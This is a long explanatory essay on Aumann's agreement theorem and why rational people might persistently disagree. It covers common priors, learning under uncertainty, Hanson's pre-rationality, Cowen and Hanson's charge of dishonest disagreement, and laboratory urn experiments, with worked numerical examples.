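Lederman wants to defend what Feldman calls the Uniqueness Thesis, which holds that a given body of evidence justifies only one attitude to a claim. The thesis seems to imply that rational people have a common prior. By Aumann's theorem, scientists who have debated for decades and still disagree would then have to be irrational, which Lederman finds implausible. If the unstated assumptions can fail, the scientists may be rational.

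### How large a gap these doubts allow

The die example contradicts Cowen and Hanson's claim about small doubts, if that claim is taken literally. When the roll is 1, Ann knows that it is 1 or 2 and Ben knows that it is low, so both are certain that they share a prior, yet they are 17 points apart. Ben is not certain, however, that Ann is certain of this. He thinks there is one chance in three that the roll is 3, in which case Ann would think there was an even chance that the roll was 4 and Ben had the other prior.

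The size of the gap still depends on how likely the failure is, as judged by an outsider who has Ann's prior and knows only what is common knowledge. The outsider thinks there is a 1/2 chance that Ben has the other prior, in which case Ben's estimate is 1/3 too low. So on average Ben's estimate is 1/6 too low, which is the gap between him and Ann.

In general, when Ann's prior and updating are sound, the gap cannot be larger than the outsider's probability that Ben's are unsound. If that probability were 1%, Ann and Ben could differ by at most one percentage point. If either of them might be at fault, the limit is the sum of the two probabilities. Cowen and Hanson are therefore right that small doubts permit only small gaps, but the doubts must be small from the outsider's position, not just from Ann's and Ben's.

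Lederman's result can thus excuse modest differences between careful scientists more easily than a wide gap. If van Inwagen were at 90% and Lewis at 10%, the outsider would have to assign each man a chance of having a faulty prior or updating incorrectly, and the two chances would have to total at least 80%. Each man would then have good reason to wonder whether he was the one at fault.

In the die example, it matters whether Ann can share her evidence. If she could tell Ben that the roll was 1 or 2, he would raise his estimate to 1/2 and the disagreement would end. If she can tell him only her estimate, hers stays at 1/2 and his at 1/3. But the disagreement would not last if it were common knowledge which prior they shared, even if Ann could never tell Ben what she had learned.

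## Two readers of the same data who never agree

Two people with different priors can still disagree after sharing all their information. Suppose Ann puts the probability of some claim at 50% and Ben puts it at 10%. Both then see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, so Ann moves to 80% and Ben to 31%. Each can work out the other's estimate exactly, and neither has a reason to change their own. Aumann's theorem doesn't apply because it assumes a common prior.

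The statistician Leonard Savage argued in 1954 that a Bayesian who gives the truth some probability will eventually learn it, as long as the evidence is informative. If so, such differences should shrink as shared evidence accumulates. Adults who have lived in the same world for decades should then hold nearly the same opinions about it, and a common prior would be a fair approximation. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2006) showed in *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* that this convergence depends on how sure people are of what the evidence means.

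### An endless series of studies

The following example adapts one of theirs. Ann and Ben want to know whether a subsidy raises investment. They read the same endless series of studies, each of which finds either that it does or that it doesn't. Both think the studies probably point the right way, but that a flaw in the standard method could make most of them wrong:

- If the subsidy works, there is an 80% chance that 70% of the studies will find that it does, and a 20% chance that only 30% will.
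- If it doesn't work, there is an 80% chance that 30% of the studies will find that it does, and a 20% chance that 70% will.

Suppose 70 of the first 100 studies find that the subsidy works. That is about 500 trillion times as probable if the long-run share is 70% as if it is 30%, so Ann and Ben can be practically certain that it is 70%. But a 70% share is only four times as probable if the subsidy works as if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio of the whole literature is therefore 4, and further studies cannot raise it because they could only confirm the 70% share.

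| | Ann | Ben | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 50% | 10% | 40 |
| If 70% of studies find that it works | 80% | 31% | 49 |
| If 30% of studies find that it works | 20% | 3% | 17 |

Acemoglu and colleagues proved that two people who read the same studies can disagree forever if both consider every share of positive findings possible, whether or not the claim is true. Neither person ever becomes certain about the claim. If they interpret the studies in the same way but start from different priors, they never agree, and both know this before the first study appears. If they interpret the studies differently, they can end in agreement only by coincidence.

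Their disagreement is consistent with an older theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, which implies that Ann and Ben will eventually make the same predictions about future evidence. Both expect 70% of the next thousand studies to be positive, and they disagree only about what the subsidy does. Acemoglu and colleagues compare this to the dispute over whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. People could agree on how often reports of the weapons would appear and still disagree on the question that mattered, whether the weapons existed.

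Two people who agree can even come to disagree by reading the same studies. Suppose Ann and Ben both start at 50% on a claim, but Ann puts the chance that most studies point the right way at 80%, and Ben puts it at 60%. If 70% of the studies support the claim, Ann moves to 80% and Ben to 60%. If 30% support it, Ann moves to 20% and Ben to 40%. They end up 20 points apart either way, and they could have predicted that gap before reading the studies. They would also move apart if their priors had differed by a point or two.

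In *Public Disagreement*, Sethi and Yildiz (2012) describe how opinions diverged during O. J. Simpson's murder trial. During jury selection, 54% of white and 10% of Black survey respondents thought Simpson guilty or probably guilty. By the end of the closing arguments, the figures were 70% and 12%. After the verdict they were 63% and 15%, still further apart than at the start. People who differ in how much they trust police evidence could diverge in this way while updating correctly. But the survey cannot rule out private information, such as respondents' own dealings with the police. Sethi and Yildiz also think selective attention to evidence is a likely cause of disagreements like this one.

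### When shared evidence does produce agreement

Acemoglu and colleagues also proved that Ann and Ben will both learn the truth if each is certain that more than half of the studies point the right way, even if they disagree about how many do. If Ben is certain that the share of positive findings will be either 90% or 10%, and it turns out to be 70%, he attributes the shortfall to chance and concludes, like Ann, that the subsidy works.

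If the two expect the same share, near-certainty brings them almost as close to agreement as certainty would. Ann would end at 99.9% and Ben at 99.1% if the 80% in the first example were 99.9%.

If Ann and Ben expect different shares of positive findings, being nearly certain of those shares may not be enough to make them agree. Suppose both start with a 50% belief that the subsidy works. Ann expects 70% positive findings if it works and 30% if it doesn't, while Ben expects 90% and 10%. Each is nearly sure of their own figures but allows for some error. The share turns out to be 70%, which convinces Ann that the subsidy works. Ben's figure was off by 20 points if the subsidy works and by 60 points if it doesn't, so he has to compare how likely he thought each error was.

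- If his errors follow a normal distribution, the bell curve, then the surer he was of his figures, the less probable a 60-point error is compared with a 20-point one. With enough initial confidence, he is almost as convinced as Ann.
- If his errors follow a distribution with heavier tails, in which the probability falls only with the square of the error, a 60-point error is one ninth as probable as a 20-point one however sure he was. He stops at 90%, ten points short of Ann.

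The gap can be much larger. In another of the paper's examples, each person thinks there is a tiny chance that the studies are worthless, in which case any share is equally likely whether or not the subsidy works. When the share turns out to be 70%, Ben, who expected 90% or 10%, concludes that the studies are worthless and returns to his prior. Before reading anything, Ann is therefore nearly certain that she will learn the truth and Ben won't, and Ben is nearly certain of the reverse. If their priors are 1/3 and 2/3, they will end up at least 33 points apart.

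Statisticians face a related problem when they suspect their model is wrong. *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (2026) shows that researchers with different priors about the form and size of a model's error can reach different conclusions even with unlimited data. The paper also constructs confidence intervals that remain valid under every prior in the class it studies, so researchers can at least report a range without deciding whose prior is right.

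Ann and Ben could reduce their doubts by testing the method on subsidies whose effects they already knew from another source. If no such test exists, collecting more studies of the same kind does not help.

### When each also has private information

Ann and Ben had no private information about the subsidy. Sethi and Yildiz studied people who have both private information and different priors, and who exchange estimates honestly. In an example based on their formulas, Ann and Ben forecast next year's inflation. Ann's prior forecast is 5% and Ben's is 2%. Each then sees a private indicator, which both consider as reliable as a prior forecast. Ann's indicator is 3% and Ben's 1%. Each first announces the midpoint of their own two numbers, so Ann says 4% and Ben says 1.5%.

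If they know each other's priors, Ann can infer that Ben's indicator was 1%, because 1.5% is halfway between his prior of 2% and 1%. Ben can infer hers in the same way. Each then averages both indicators with their own prior, which gives 3% for Ann and 2% for Ben. They have now used all the private information, so the remaining one-point gap comes entirely from their priors, and talking further will not change it.

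Now suppose they don't know each other's priors. Ann knows only that Ben's was drawn from a range centered on 2%, and Ben knows only that hers was drawn from a range centered on 5%. When Ben says 1.5%, Ann cannot tell how much his indicator influenced that estimate, so she gives it less weight. With a typical spread of one point in the priors and in the indicators' errors, they end at 3.4% and 1.8%. More rounds are useless, since anyone could calculate their second announcements from the first. Part of the lasting gap now comes from information that stays private only because neither can separate the other's evidence from the other's prior.

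Hidden priors can also make two people disagree when their priors and data are the same. In an example of Sethi and Yildiz's, Ann and Ben each have a prior forecast of 1, see an indicator of 1, and announce 1. But Ann expected Ben's prior to be about 2, so she takes his announcement as a sign of a low indicator and lowers her forecast to 0.8. Ben expected her prior to be about 0, so he raises his to 1.2, and neither forecast changes after that.

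The result changes if the priors are correlated, for example because Ann and Ben had some of the same teachers. Ann can then use her own prior to estimate Ben's, so her response to his announcement reveals information about her prior. With a correlation of one half, her second announcement would be 3.33%. If she had instead reached her first estimate of 4% from a prior of 6% and an indicator of 2%, she would have expected Ben's prior to be higher, and her second announcement would be 3.22%. Ben can therefore infer her prior, and from that her indicator. Ann can do the same with his, and their third announcements are 3% and 2%, the same as if they had known each other's priors from the start.

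Sethi and Yildiz proved that, apart from rare coincidences, talk spreads all the private information in a group of any size as long as each person's prior is correlated with at least one other person's. Even a very slight correlation is enough. Any disagreement that remains then comes only from the difference in priors.

They regard the speed of this process as an artifact of their simplifying assumptions. Ben has to tell 3.33% from 3.22%, know the exact correlation and trust Ann to have calculated just as precisely. People who can't do this may behave as if their priors were unrelated. If a fixed amount of evidence is divided among very many such people, each person's estimate reflects almost only their prior. The others learn almost nothing from hearing it, and any two people end up about as far apart as their priors were.

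### Whether rational people may have different priors

Both of these models take different priors as given, whereas Harsanyi and Aumann held that rational people's probabilities should differ only when their information does. Aumann allowed "information" to include experience, which makes the doctrine more plausible but also removes a justification for disagreement. If Ann trusts the subsidy studies because she once worked on such studies, her trust rests on private information, and Ben should update on it when she reports it. Only the disagreement that remains after that can come from different priors.

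According to Hédoin's *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory* (2016), Harsanyi later took the stronger view that criteria such as simplicity could fix the probabilities a rational person should use in a given situation.

The economist Stephen Morris (1995) asked why anyone should accept this. In Savage's theory, which economists use to describe rational choice, each person has their own probabilities and their own utilities, which measure how much they value each outcome. Economists accept personal utilities, so they do not call Ann irrational for liking tea more than Ben does. Morris asked why they had not accepted personal probabilities too.

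A common defense of assuming common priors is that without them a theorist could explain any behavior by choosing suitable beliefs. Hédoin replies that a theorist could do the same with preferences, which economists allow to vary. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* argues that some outcomes remain impossible even when the assumption is relaxed. Even if common priors make theories more useful, that is not evidence about what Ann and Ben ought to believe.

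The economist Faruk Gul objected that it is unclear what the assumption means. In *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998), he distinguished two readings:

- On the first, there really was an earlier time at which people had no private information, and the prior is what they believed then. But a Bayesian has no reason to assume that everyone believed the same thing at that time.
- On the second, there was no such time. People have only their present beliefs, including their beliefs about each other's beliefs, and the prior is a mathematical device for summarizing them. It is then hard to see what someone claims about real people by saying that their priors are equal.

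Aumann replied in the same year. According to Hédoin, Aumann argued that the earlier time can be hypothetical, since arguments from axioms often depend on situations that never existed. He then proved that people have a common prior if those with the same information always have the same probabilities and everyone updates by Bayes' rule. Hédoin calls this defense tautological because the first condition already amounts to the common prior assumption. The defense therefore gives Morris no reason to accept that condition.

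Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, addressed Gul's second reading more directly by defining versions of the assumption in terms of people's present beliefs. One way to do this uses betting, because in a model with finitely many states, people lack a common prior exactly when there is a bet that each would expect to profit from, whatever the true state. Ann, at 80%, and Ben, at 31%, would both want to bet at even stakes on whether the subsidy works, and would still want to after learning each other's estimates. So the assumption does have meaning for real people, though whether violating it is irrational remains an open question.

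Aumann also wrote that there was no evidence, or even argument, that people could have different priors and know it. Hédoin finds this surprising and cites sports betting. Sports betting and the volume of trade in financial markets are both weak evidence of known differences in priors, because they could have other causes.

Hédoin has a better argument about events that depend on people's beliefs, such as bank runs. Even if there were a rational standard for choosing priors, Ann should use it to predict a run only if she expects the other depositors to use it too, and she can't infer from the standard whether they will.

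### Where priors come from

Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, defends common priors without assuming that people with the same information must agree. The argument concerns only whether one person's beliefs, including beliefs about how they got their prior, are consistent with each other. Hanson gives the intuition in a later blog post, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*. If you learned that someone had put a probe in your brain a few minutes ago and randomly changed your prior, you would probably want to reverse the change.

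The paper's main example is a pair of astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. Suppose Ann's prior probability that it is finite is 80% and Ben's is 30%.

1. Imagine Ann before she has any prior, when she does not know which prior she or Ben will get. Her pre-prior gives a probability to each combination of a universe and an assignment of priors, such as "the universe is finite, Ann gets the 80% prior and Ben gets the 30% one".
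2. Hanson requires Ann's prior to equal what she gets by updating her pre-prior on the news of who received which prior. He calls this condition pre-rationality. Given the actual assignment, her pre-prior must therefore make a finite universe 80% probable.
3. If nature had swapped the two priors, Ann would have had the 30% one. Given the swapped assignment, her pre-prior must therefore make a finite universe 30% probable.
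4. If Ann thought a swap was just as likely as the actual assignment whatever the size of the universe, learning who got which prior would tell her nothing about that size. The two probabilities would then be equal. Since they are 80% and 30%, she must think that the assignment of priors depended on the size of the universe.

If Ann thinks the two assignments equally likely overall, her pre-prior has to be:

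| Assignment | Finite universe | Infinite universe |
|---|---|---|
| Ann gets 80%, Ben gets 30% | 40% | 10% |
| Ann gets 30%, Ben gets 80% | 15% | 35% |

Ann must therefore believe that she had a 73% chance of getting the 80% prior if the universe is finite (40 out of 55), but only a 22% chance if it is infinite (10 out of 45). She must also believe that once her own prior is known, Ben's prior provides no further evidence about the universe. Ben must believe the same with the roles reversed. Hanson summarizes this as each thinking "my prior had special origins".

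Such beliefs are hard to reconcile with what people know about heredity. If a gene made people optimistic, a child would be no more likely to inherit it in a world where optimism was justified, and a sister's genes would be as reliable a guide to the truth as her brother's. Hanson argues that the same is true of attitudes that children copy from the adults around them. Some children may be better at learning from what they see, but that gives them better information rather than a better prior.

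It follows that two people who agree about how their priors arose must have the same prior. If Ann and Ben had the same pre-prior, updating it on the same assignment would give both the same probability, and pre-rationality requires each of them to have that probability as their prior. The same holds if either of them accepts that a swap was possible and equally likely whatever the size of the universe, even if their pre-priors differ in other ways. A self-favouring prior like the one that could have divided van Inwagen and Lewis also becomes harder to defend, because each man would need to explain why his way of thinking came to be more reliable than the other's.

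One can object that nobody ever had a pre-prior, so it is unclear why Ann's real beliefs should match those of an imaginary earlier self. This resembles Gul's complaint about the prior itself. Hanson answers that the pre-prior represents Ann's current beliefs about what caused her prior. These can include what she has since learned about genetics, because the argument still works when all the probabilities are conditional on background information. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* describes the condition as treating the details of one's own creation like an update, and finds Hanson's argument worth careful consideration but "not clearly right".

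The argument also requires Ann to accept that she could have had Ben's prior. If she gives a swap of priors zero probability, perhaps because she thinks anyone with Ben's prior would not have been her, pre-rationality does not limit what she would have believed after the swap. That view is hard to maintain about a trait she could have inherited from her other parent, but easier if the prior is part of how she reasons about everything.

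A more serious difficulty is what Ann should do if her prior and pre-prior conflict. A comment in *Reunderstanding Robin Hanson's Pre-Rationality* recommends changing the prior to match the pre-prior. This is sensible if she is surer of how genes work than of the size of the universe. But Hanson does not require people to have the same pre-prior. If Ann's gave a finite universe 60% and Ben's gave it 40%, each could revise their prior accordingly and they would still disagree. Assessing where the two pre-priors came from would take another set of probabilities, about which Ann and Ben might also differ.

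Hanson's argument is therefore strongest against people who accept an ordinary account of where their opinions came from but still favor those opinions. Cowen and Hanson ask whether such people disagree honestly.

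## Cowen and Hanson's two witnesses and the charge of dishonesty

The main example in *Are Disagreements Honest?* is a pair of witnesses. John hears a noise, looks out of his window and sees a car speeding away. Mary sees the same car from a nearby window. There may have been a shooting or a hit-and-run, so the kind of car matters. John at first thinks it was an old tan Ford, and he tells Mary so. Mary at first thinks it was a newer brown Chevy, but she takes John's opinion into account before giving her own.

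Either of them could have misperceived the car, and Cowen and Hanson see no reason for Mary to favor her own impression just because it is hers. If she has perfect eyesight and he is short-sighted, both should give hers more weight. If they aren't sure who sees better, they can also pool what they know about their eyesight, such as which of them wears glasses.

First impressions also depend on things other than evidence, such as a person's mood or what they were just thinking about. John cannot tell which frame of mind is most reliable, so he should want to average impressions formed in several, including Mary's.

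### From the theorem to the charge

Real witnesses often go on disagreeing. Cowen and Hanson's explanation has five steps:

1. By Aumann's theorem, private information alone cannot explain a disagreement that is common knowledge.
2. Differing priors can explain it.
3. The likeliest difference is that each has a self-favouring prior. People can disagree about more topics than their DNA has room to encode opinions on, so they can't be born with a separate prior for each. But one inborn belief, that they reason better than others, is enough. Whatever opinion John picks up by chance, he will then defend it against Mary's.
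4. People condemn this belief in others. They complain about the administrator who favors his own son for a school award, and about the manager who trusts his own judgment on an engineering question over that of better-qualified subordinates.
5. So in a typical disagreement, both sides break a standard to which they hold other people.

"Dishonest" refers to this last step. Cowen and Hanson call a disagreement dishonest when it arises mainly because the disputants systematically violate the standards of rationality that they profess and apply to others. They considered and rejected the idea that people simply misreport their opinions, because most people have a strong impression that they believe what they say. The usual fault is self-deception rather than lying. If Mary asks John why he thinks so highly of himself, he will point to a project that went well and believe that this is the reason.

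The argument avoids the question of whether rational people may have different priors. It requires only that people disapprove of one particular kind.

Cowen and Hanson's own objection to a self-favouring prior is that it depends on who holds it. Suppose John thinks he reasons better than Mary, but admits that if he had been Mary, he would have considered Mary the better reasoner. His answer changes with which of them he is, even though each person's education, experience and intelligence are the same in both cases. This prior breaks a rule that Cowen and Hanson call indexical independence, after "indexical" words such as "I", whose meaning depends on the speaker.

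### Predicting the other's next answer

Aumann's theorem describes the end of a conversation, when neither person has anything left to learn, but most arguments stop earlier. In *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2009) therefore concluded that the theorem was less relevant to real people than he had thought before working through the proof. Honest people with a common prior may still disagree because they don't have time to finish the exchange.

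One reader replied that people who are stuck for this reason should say they are unsure what to think. They might still have to act on different guesses, but neither side would have grounds to call its own guess better. In practice, people in a stalled argument are usually sure of their opinions. Wei Dai found the reader's suggestion sensible and wondered whether people fail to follow it only because nobody has told them to.

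Hanson (2002) proved a result in *Disagreement is unpredictable* that gives a further answer, because it applies at any point in a conversation. If two people have a common prior, neither can tell the other whether the other's later estimate will be higher or lower than the speaker's current one.

The proof applies Aumann's averaging argument to M, the cell of the meet that contains the true state. Mary's estimate and the estimate she expects John to give later have the same average over M, so the difference between them must average zero. If it were common knowledge that she expected his estimate to be higher than hers, the difference would be positive everywhere in M and could not average zero.

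The prediction has to be public, as the earlier four-sided die example shows. On a roll of 2, Ann's estimate was 1/2 and she knew Ben's was 1/3, so she could privately predict that his next estimate would be lower than hers. If the roll had been 3 or 4, she would have expected his estimate to be higher than hers, averaging 2/3. So if she tells him his estimate will be lower, he can infer that the roll is 1 or 2. He then moves to 1/2, which matches her estimate and makes her prediction wrong.

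Hanson's result still holds if either person receives new private evidence before the next answer. Unfinished conversations and new evidence can therefore explain why two people disagree, but not why each can openly predict which way the other will differ. In *The Communication Cost of Agreement*, Aaronson derives the same result from a symmetry: at every stage, what Alice expects Bob to think equals what Bob expects Alice to think, though he notes that real life is nothing like this.

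### A pair that fails the test

Suppose John says that the car is six years old, and Mary, having heard this, says three. Mary should then expect John's next estimate to be three on average, as in Aaronson's example about quantum computers. Cowen and Hanson observe that a real person in Mary's position could usually predict that John will say more than three.

Suppose that over several turns, each of them always gives two-thirds of the weight to their own last answer and one-third to the other's.

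| Speaker | Estimated age of the car in years | Compared with the other's last answer |
|---|---|---|
| John | 6.0 | |
| Mary | 3.0 | |
| John | 5.0 | 2.0 higher |
| Mary | 3.7 | 1.3 lower |
| John | 4.6 | 0.9 higher |
| Mary | 4.0 | 0.6 lower |

John and Mary's replies are predictable, even though the two seem open-minded and are on course to agree at 4.2 years. Each moves toward the other with every reply, but John's estimate is always higher than Mary's last one and hers is always lower than his, so either could predict whether the next estimate will be higher or lower. In a rational exchange, the estimates would follow a random walk, each starting from the one before. A single conversation might follow John and Mary's pattern by chance, but a pair who did this regularly would be failing to use what they heard.

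The test is too strict for people who know that they make mistakes. *A Model Disagreement*, a post on Overcoming Bias, describes two people who take turns estimating a quantity. Before each turn, the speaker sees one new clue. If both reason perfectly, each should give no weight to their own last answer and adjust the other's for the new clue. If both make random errors about as large as a typical clue, and allow for this, each should give a weight of 0.39 to their own last answer and 0.57 to the other's, because the other's answer may contain an error that their own earlier answer helps to correct.

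Such a pair would also fail Hanson's test, though without being dishonest. But in the post's examples with two equally able people, neither should give more weight to their own last answer than to the other's, so John and Mary's two-thirds needs another explanation. In the post's example where one person is both better informed and less prone to error, that person gives a weight of 0.76 to their own last answer and 0.24 to the other's, while the other person gives 0.12 to their own and 0.81 to the better reasoner's. A difference in ability can justify one person in trusting their own answer more, but then the other person should also favor that answer.

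### What error-prone people must disagree about

Perhaps John and Mary disagree because they have different evidence and also make different mistakes in interpreting it. In *For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?*, Hanson (2003) considered people who want to be Bayesians with a common prior but cannot do all the calculations. Each person's estimate is the one a perfect reasoner would make from that person's evidence, plus an error.

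Suppose it is common knowledge that John's estimate is six years and Mary's is three. In its simplest form, the argument runs as follows:

1. Take all the situations consistent with what is common knowledge between them. By Aumann's averaging argument, perfect reasoners with John's evidence and with Mary's would give the same estimate on average, say five years.
2. John's error is therefore +1 on average and Mary's is −2. Whatever the number in step 1, his average error must be three years higher than hers.
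3. John believes that his own errors average zero, since otherwise he would have corrected his estimate. So he must think that Mary's average error is −3.
4. Mary believes that her own errors average zero, so she must think that John's average error is +3.

They therefore disagree about each other's average error by as much as they disagree about the car. An average error is taken over all of these situations, so it is the same whichever of them is real, and what John saw from his window has no bearing on it.

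Hanson developed this argument in his doctoral thesis, *Four Puzzles in Information and Politics*, which compares such a disagreement to one about pi. Two people agree on the size of a gold coin and the price of gold, but value the coin differently because one takes pi to be 3.14 and the other 22/7. Each knows which approximation the other uses, so more information about the coin would not resolve their disagreement.

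The theorem leaves several explanations for a lasting disagreement, but private information about the car is not one of them. The two people may not want to be Bayesians, may have different priors, may disagree about a pure matter of computation, or may have overlooked simple consequences of their own fallibility, such as steps 3 and 4. Hanson left open whether a disagreement about computation is irrational, so the theorem alone doesn't show that John or Mary is at fault.

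A reader of Wei Dai's post *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement* objected that real people's estimates rarely satisfy even the theorem's modest consistency requirements. Someone who faces a lasting disagreement can therefore change their mind either about the topic or about whether both people are rational enough for the theorem to apply. This is correct, but it gives neither person a reason to conclude that the other is the irrational one.

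### Evidence of being the better reasoner

The third step of Cowen and Hanson's argument requires that people usually lack good evidence that they reason better than others. Cowen and Hanson cite surveys that suggest this is true. In one, 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. In another, almost half of the sociologists expected to become one of the top ten leaders in their field.

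Given the first figure, such a belief is weak evidence of its own truth. Suppose half of all professors are better than their average colleague, and all of these think so. Then 50 of every 94 who think so are right. Learning that a professor holds this belief raises the probability that it is true from 50% to only 53%.

In *Diverging Opinions*, Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012) also found that people in an experiment discounted information that reached them through other people's decisions, but not the same kind of information when they saw it directly.

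Some people do have better evidence than those who disagree with them. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2018), called his intellectual opponents and most of his allies irrational, then asked whether he was any different. His defense was that he reflects on his own irrationality every day, weighs each sentence for accuracy and is willing to bet on his claims. Someone deceiving himself could sincerely say the first two things, so bets are more useful because they leave a record of who was right.

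However, both sides can see a record. *Ingroup deference*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises this objection when discussing whether a good record entitles a group to trust its own members more. If Mary has won most of her bets and John has lost most of his, both should give her opinion more weight, and they should then agree. Evidence that one person reasons better can sustain a disagreement only if the other person doesn't know about it or gives it too little weight.

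Caplan discussed such a case on Econlib (2015). In George Orwell's *1984*, O'Brien, a brilliant officer of the Thought Police, tortures Winston Smith. Winston thinks O'Brien has already examined and rejected every idea Winston has ever had, and concludes that he, not O'Brien, must be mad. Caplan replies that the theorem applies only if both men are "meta-rational", Cowen and Hanson's term for honest truth-seekers who form opinions as if they understood the theory of disagreement and have no self-favouring priors. Otherwise, Caplan adds, Winston is underrating himself, and the torture is further evidence that O'Brien isn't credible.

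Cowen and Hanson accept that someone who was sure of being meta-rational might feel bolder about disagreeing with people who mostly are not, but they doubt that anyone can be so sure. If two meta-rational people had a long conversation, they should recognize each other and stop having dishonest disagreements. If one in ten thousand of the world's two million academics were meta-rational, and each academic had a thousand long conversations with random colleagues, there should be about ten pairs who have stopped disagreeing dishonestly. Cowen and Hanson know of none, apart from cult-like or fan-like relationships, and they infer that very few people can be meta-rational.

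This inference is weak because two economists could easily fail to notice ten pairs among two million people. But if one academic in a hundred were meta-rational, the same formula would give 100,000 pairs, and it would be strange if nobody had noticed. The calculation is therefore good evidence that meta-rational people are uncommon, but poor evidence about whether a few hundred exist.

### A defense of favoring one's own view

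Taylor and Bosworth (2020), in *Agreeing to disagree politically*, accept that rational people can have large, lasting and predictable disagreements about facts only if someone gives undue weight to their own judgment. They extend the argument to politics by adding that a liberal, in the philosopher John Rawls's sense, must not give extra weight to their own values in public debate just because those values are theirs. Reasonable people who also reason well about facts should therefore agree even on policy.

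They also point out that the argument can be reversed. A reader who is more confident that reasonable people can disagree about policy than that reason requires such impartiality may conclude that it is sometimes acceptable to favor beliefs, interests or values because they are one's own. Taylor and Bosworth suggest that moral statements may be indexical, like "I am hungry", which can be true when John says it and false when Mary does.

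This might explain a dispute about how much equality matters, although it implies that the two sides contradict each other less than they thought. It does little to help the witnesses, because the car's age doesn't depend on who is speaking.

### Do people hold themselves to the standard?

The fourth step infers people's standards from their complaints about others. Cowen and Hanson admit that most people have never taken a position on which priors are rational and would struggle to understand the question. They cite no survey that asks people directly.

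The complaints can be read more mildly. On this reading, people object to the administrator who favors his son because he lacks sufficient reason to think his son is the best candidate. The standard is then that nobody should favor themselves without good evidence. John thinks he has good evidence, so he accepts the standard but misapplies it. Cowen and Hanson would call this self-deception, but he could also just be mistaken about how strong his evidence is.

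Their example of a judge with a personal interest in a case supports them better. People expect such a judge to step aside even if he feels certain he can be fair, so they don't accept a person's own confidence as proof of impartiality. But this is a rule about who should decide a case, and it doesn't settle what the judge should believe about himself.

Others object to the word "dishonest". One reader of Caplan's post thought the proper conclusion was that most debaters have different priors. Cowen and Hanson agree, but they charge that people would disapprove of these particular priors in anyone else. A reader of Wei Dai's post argued that it is hard to call people dishonest if they believe what they say, even if they came to believe it because sincerity makes them more persuasive. Cowen and Hanson describe salesmen in the same way, so this dispute is mostly about a word. They also call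 people with self-favouring priors hypocritical, which describes the charge more accurately.

Cowen and Hanson leave open another response to the charge. People who reject it can accept self-favouring priors as rational and stop criticizing others for beliefs that result from them. This position is consistent, but it would mean giving up many ordinary complaints about bias.

### Whether the argument condemns its authors

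Cowen and Hanson do not exempt themselves. They report that academics who accept their conclusion go on disagreeing, even with one another, and they take this as a sign that most people do not fundamentally put truth first. In a 2001 exchange about the paper, *Re: How You Do Not Tell the Truth*, Hanson first said it took no side on which assumption of the theory was wrong. The programmer Hal Finney replied that it argued strongly against the assumption that people seek the truth, and Hanson conceded the point. If Cowen and Hanson also fail to meet their own standard, they are further examples of what they describe, which is not evidence against their argument.

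Disagreement about the thesis itself is more awkward for Cowen and Hanson. If most people deny that they deceive themselves in this way, Cowen and Hanson's own advice suggests giving those denials some weight. They acknowledge in a footnote that a good theory of self-deception should prevail when applied to disputes about self-deception, and that widespread rejection would make this harder. But people readily accept that others flatter themselves, and make an exception only for themselves. If a hundred people all think this way, each person's denial is rejected by the 99 others.

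Cowen and Hanson offer no general method for disagreeing more honestly. Agreeing with everyone is impossible because other people disagree with each other, including about what would count as a middle position. Cowen and Hanson suggest looking for signs of self-deception, such as self-interest, emotional arousal or an unwillingness to consider contrary arguments, and disagreeing only with people who show them more strongly than oneself. They warn that a self-deceiver could choose whichever signs favor him. They also list an inability to state supporting arguments as a sign. This would count against van Inwagen's incommunicable insight, and a listener could easily hold it against someone who has good evidence but has promised to keep it secret.

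## Dice and urns in the laboratory

People who argue about politics or free will usually differ in several ways at once, so an observer can't tell whether private information, different priors or bad reasoning explains their disagreement. A laboratory experiment can separate these causes. The experimenter gives subjects a common prior by telling them how likely each of two urns is to be used, and gives each subject private information by showing them a few draws that the others don't see. Subjects earn money for accurate estimates and learn something about what the others think. If they learn enough to work out one another's draws and still disagree, private information doesn't explain the disagreement.

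With this method, the experimenter can tell subjects that two urns are equally likely, but not how well other subjects reason. Subjects' priors about each other's reasoning are therefore uncontrolled and may be self-favouring.

### Three subjects and thirty throws

McKelvey and Page tested whether people pool what they know when they hear only their group's average estimate, as their 1986 theorem suggests. Each member of a group of three privately saw ten throws from a shared random source, which produced successes either 60% or 40% of the time. Subjects then reported the probability that it was the 60% source, saw their group's average and reported again, for five rounds.

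Suppose the two sources are equally likely at first, and Ann, Ben and Carl see 4, 8 and 5 successes. Each success multiplies the odds on the 60% source by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5.

| | Successes | Failures | Odds on the 60% source | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4 | 6 | 0.44 to 1 | 31% |
| Ben | 8 | 2 | 11.4 to 1 | 92% |
| Carl | 5 | 5 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Pooled information | 17 | 13 | 5.1 to 1 | 84% |

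The average of the three first reports is 57.6%. Ann can work out from this average that the other two reports add up to about 142 points. Only results of five and eight successes give that total, so she knows that there were 17 successes in all and raises her estimate from 31% to 84%. Ben and Carl can make the same calculation. In McKelvey and Page's model, perfect reasoners have pooled all their information by the third round.

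The pooled estimate of 84% is much higher than the average of 58%. If all three adopted the average, they would agree, but without using much of their evidence. Carl's five successes favor neither source, so they should not change the estimate based on Ann's and Ben's throws, but including his 50% in an average lowers it.

McKelvey and Page found that the model roughly predicted their subjects' behavior, but that subjects drew inferences from the averages clearly less efficiently than perfect reasoners would, and so pooled only part of their evidence. When the experimenters finally showed everyone all thirty throws, the estimates jumped. Different priors are therefore an unlikely explanation for the earlier disagreement, because people who differed about the source itself would have kept disagreeing after seeing the same throws.

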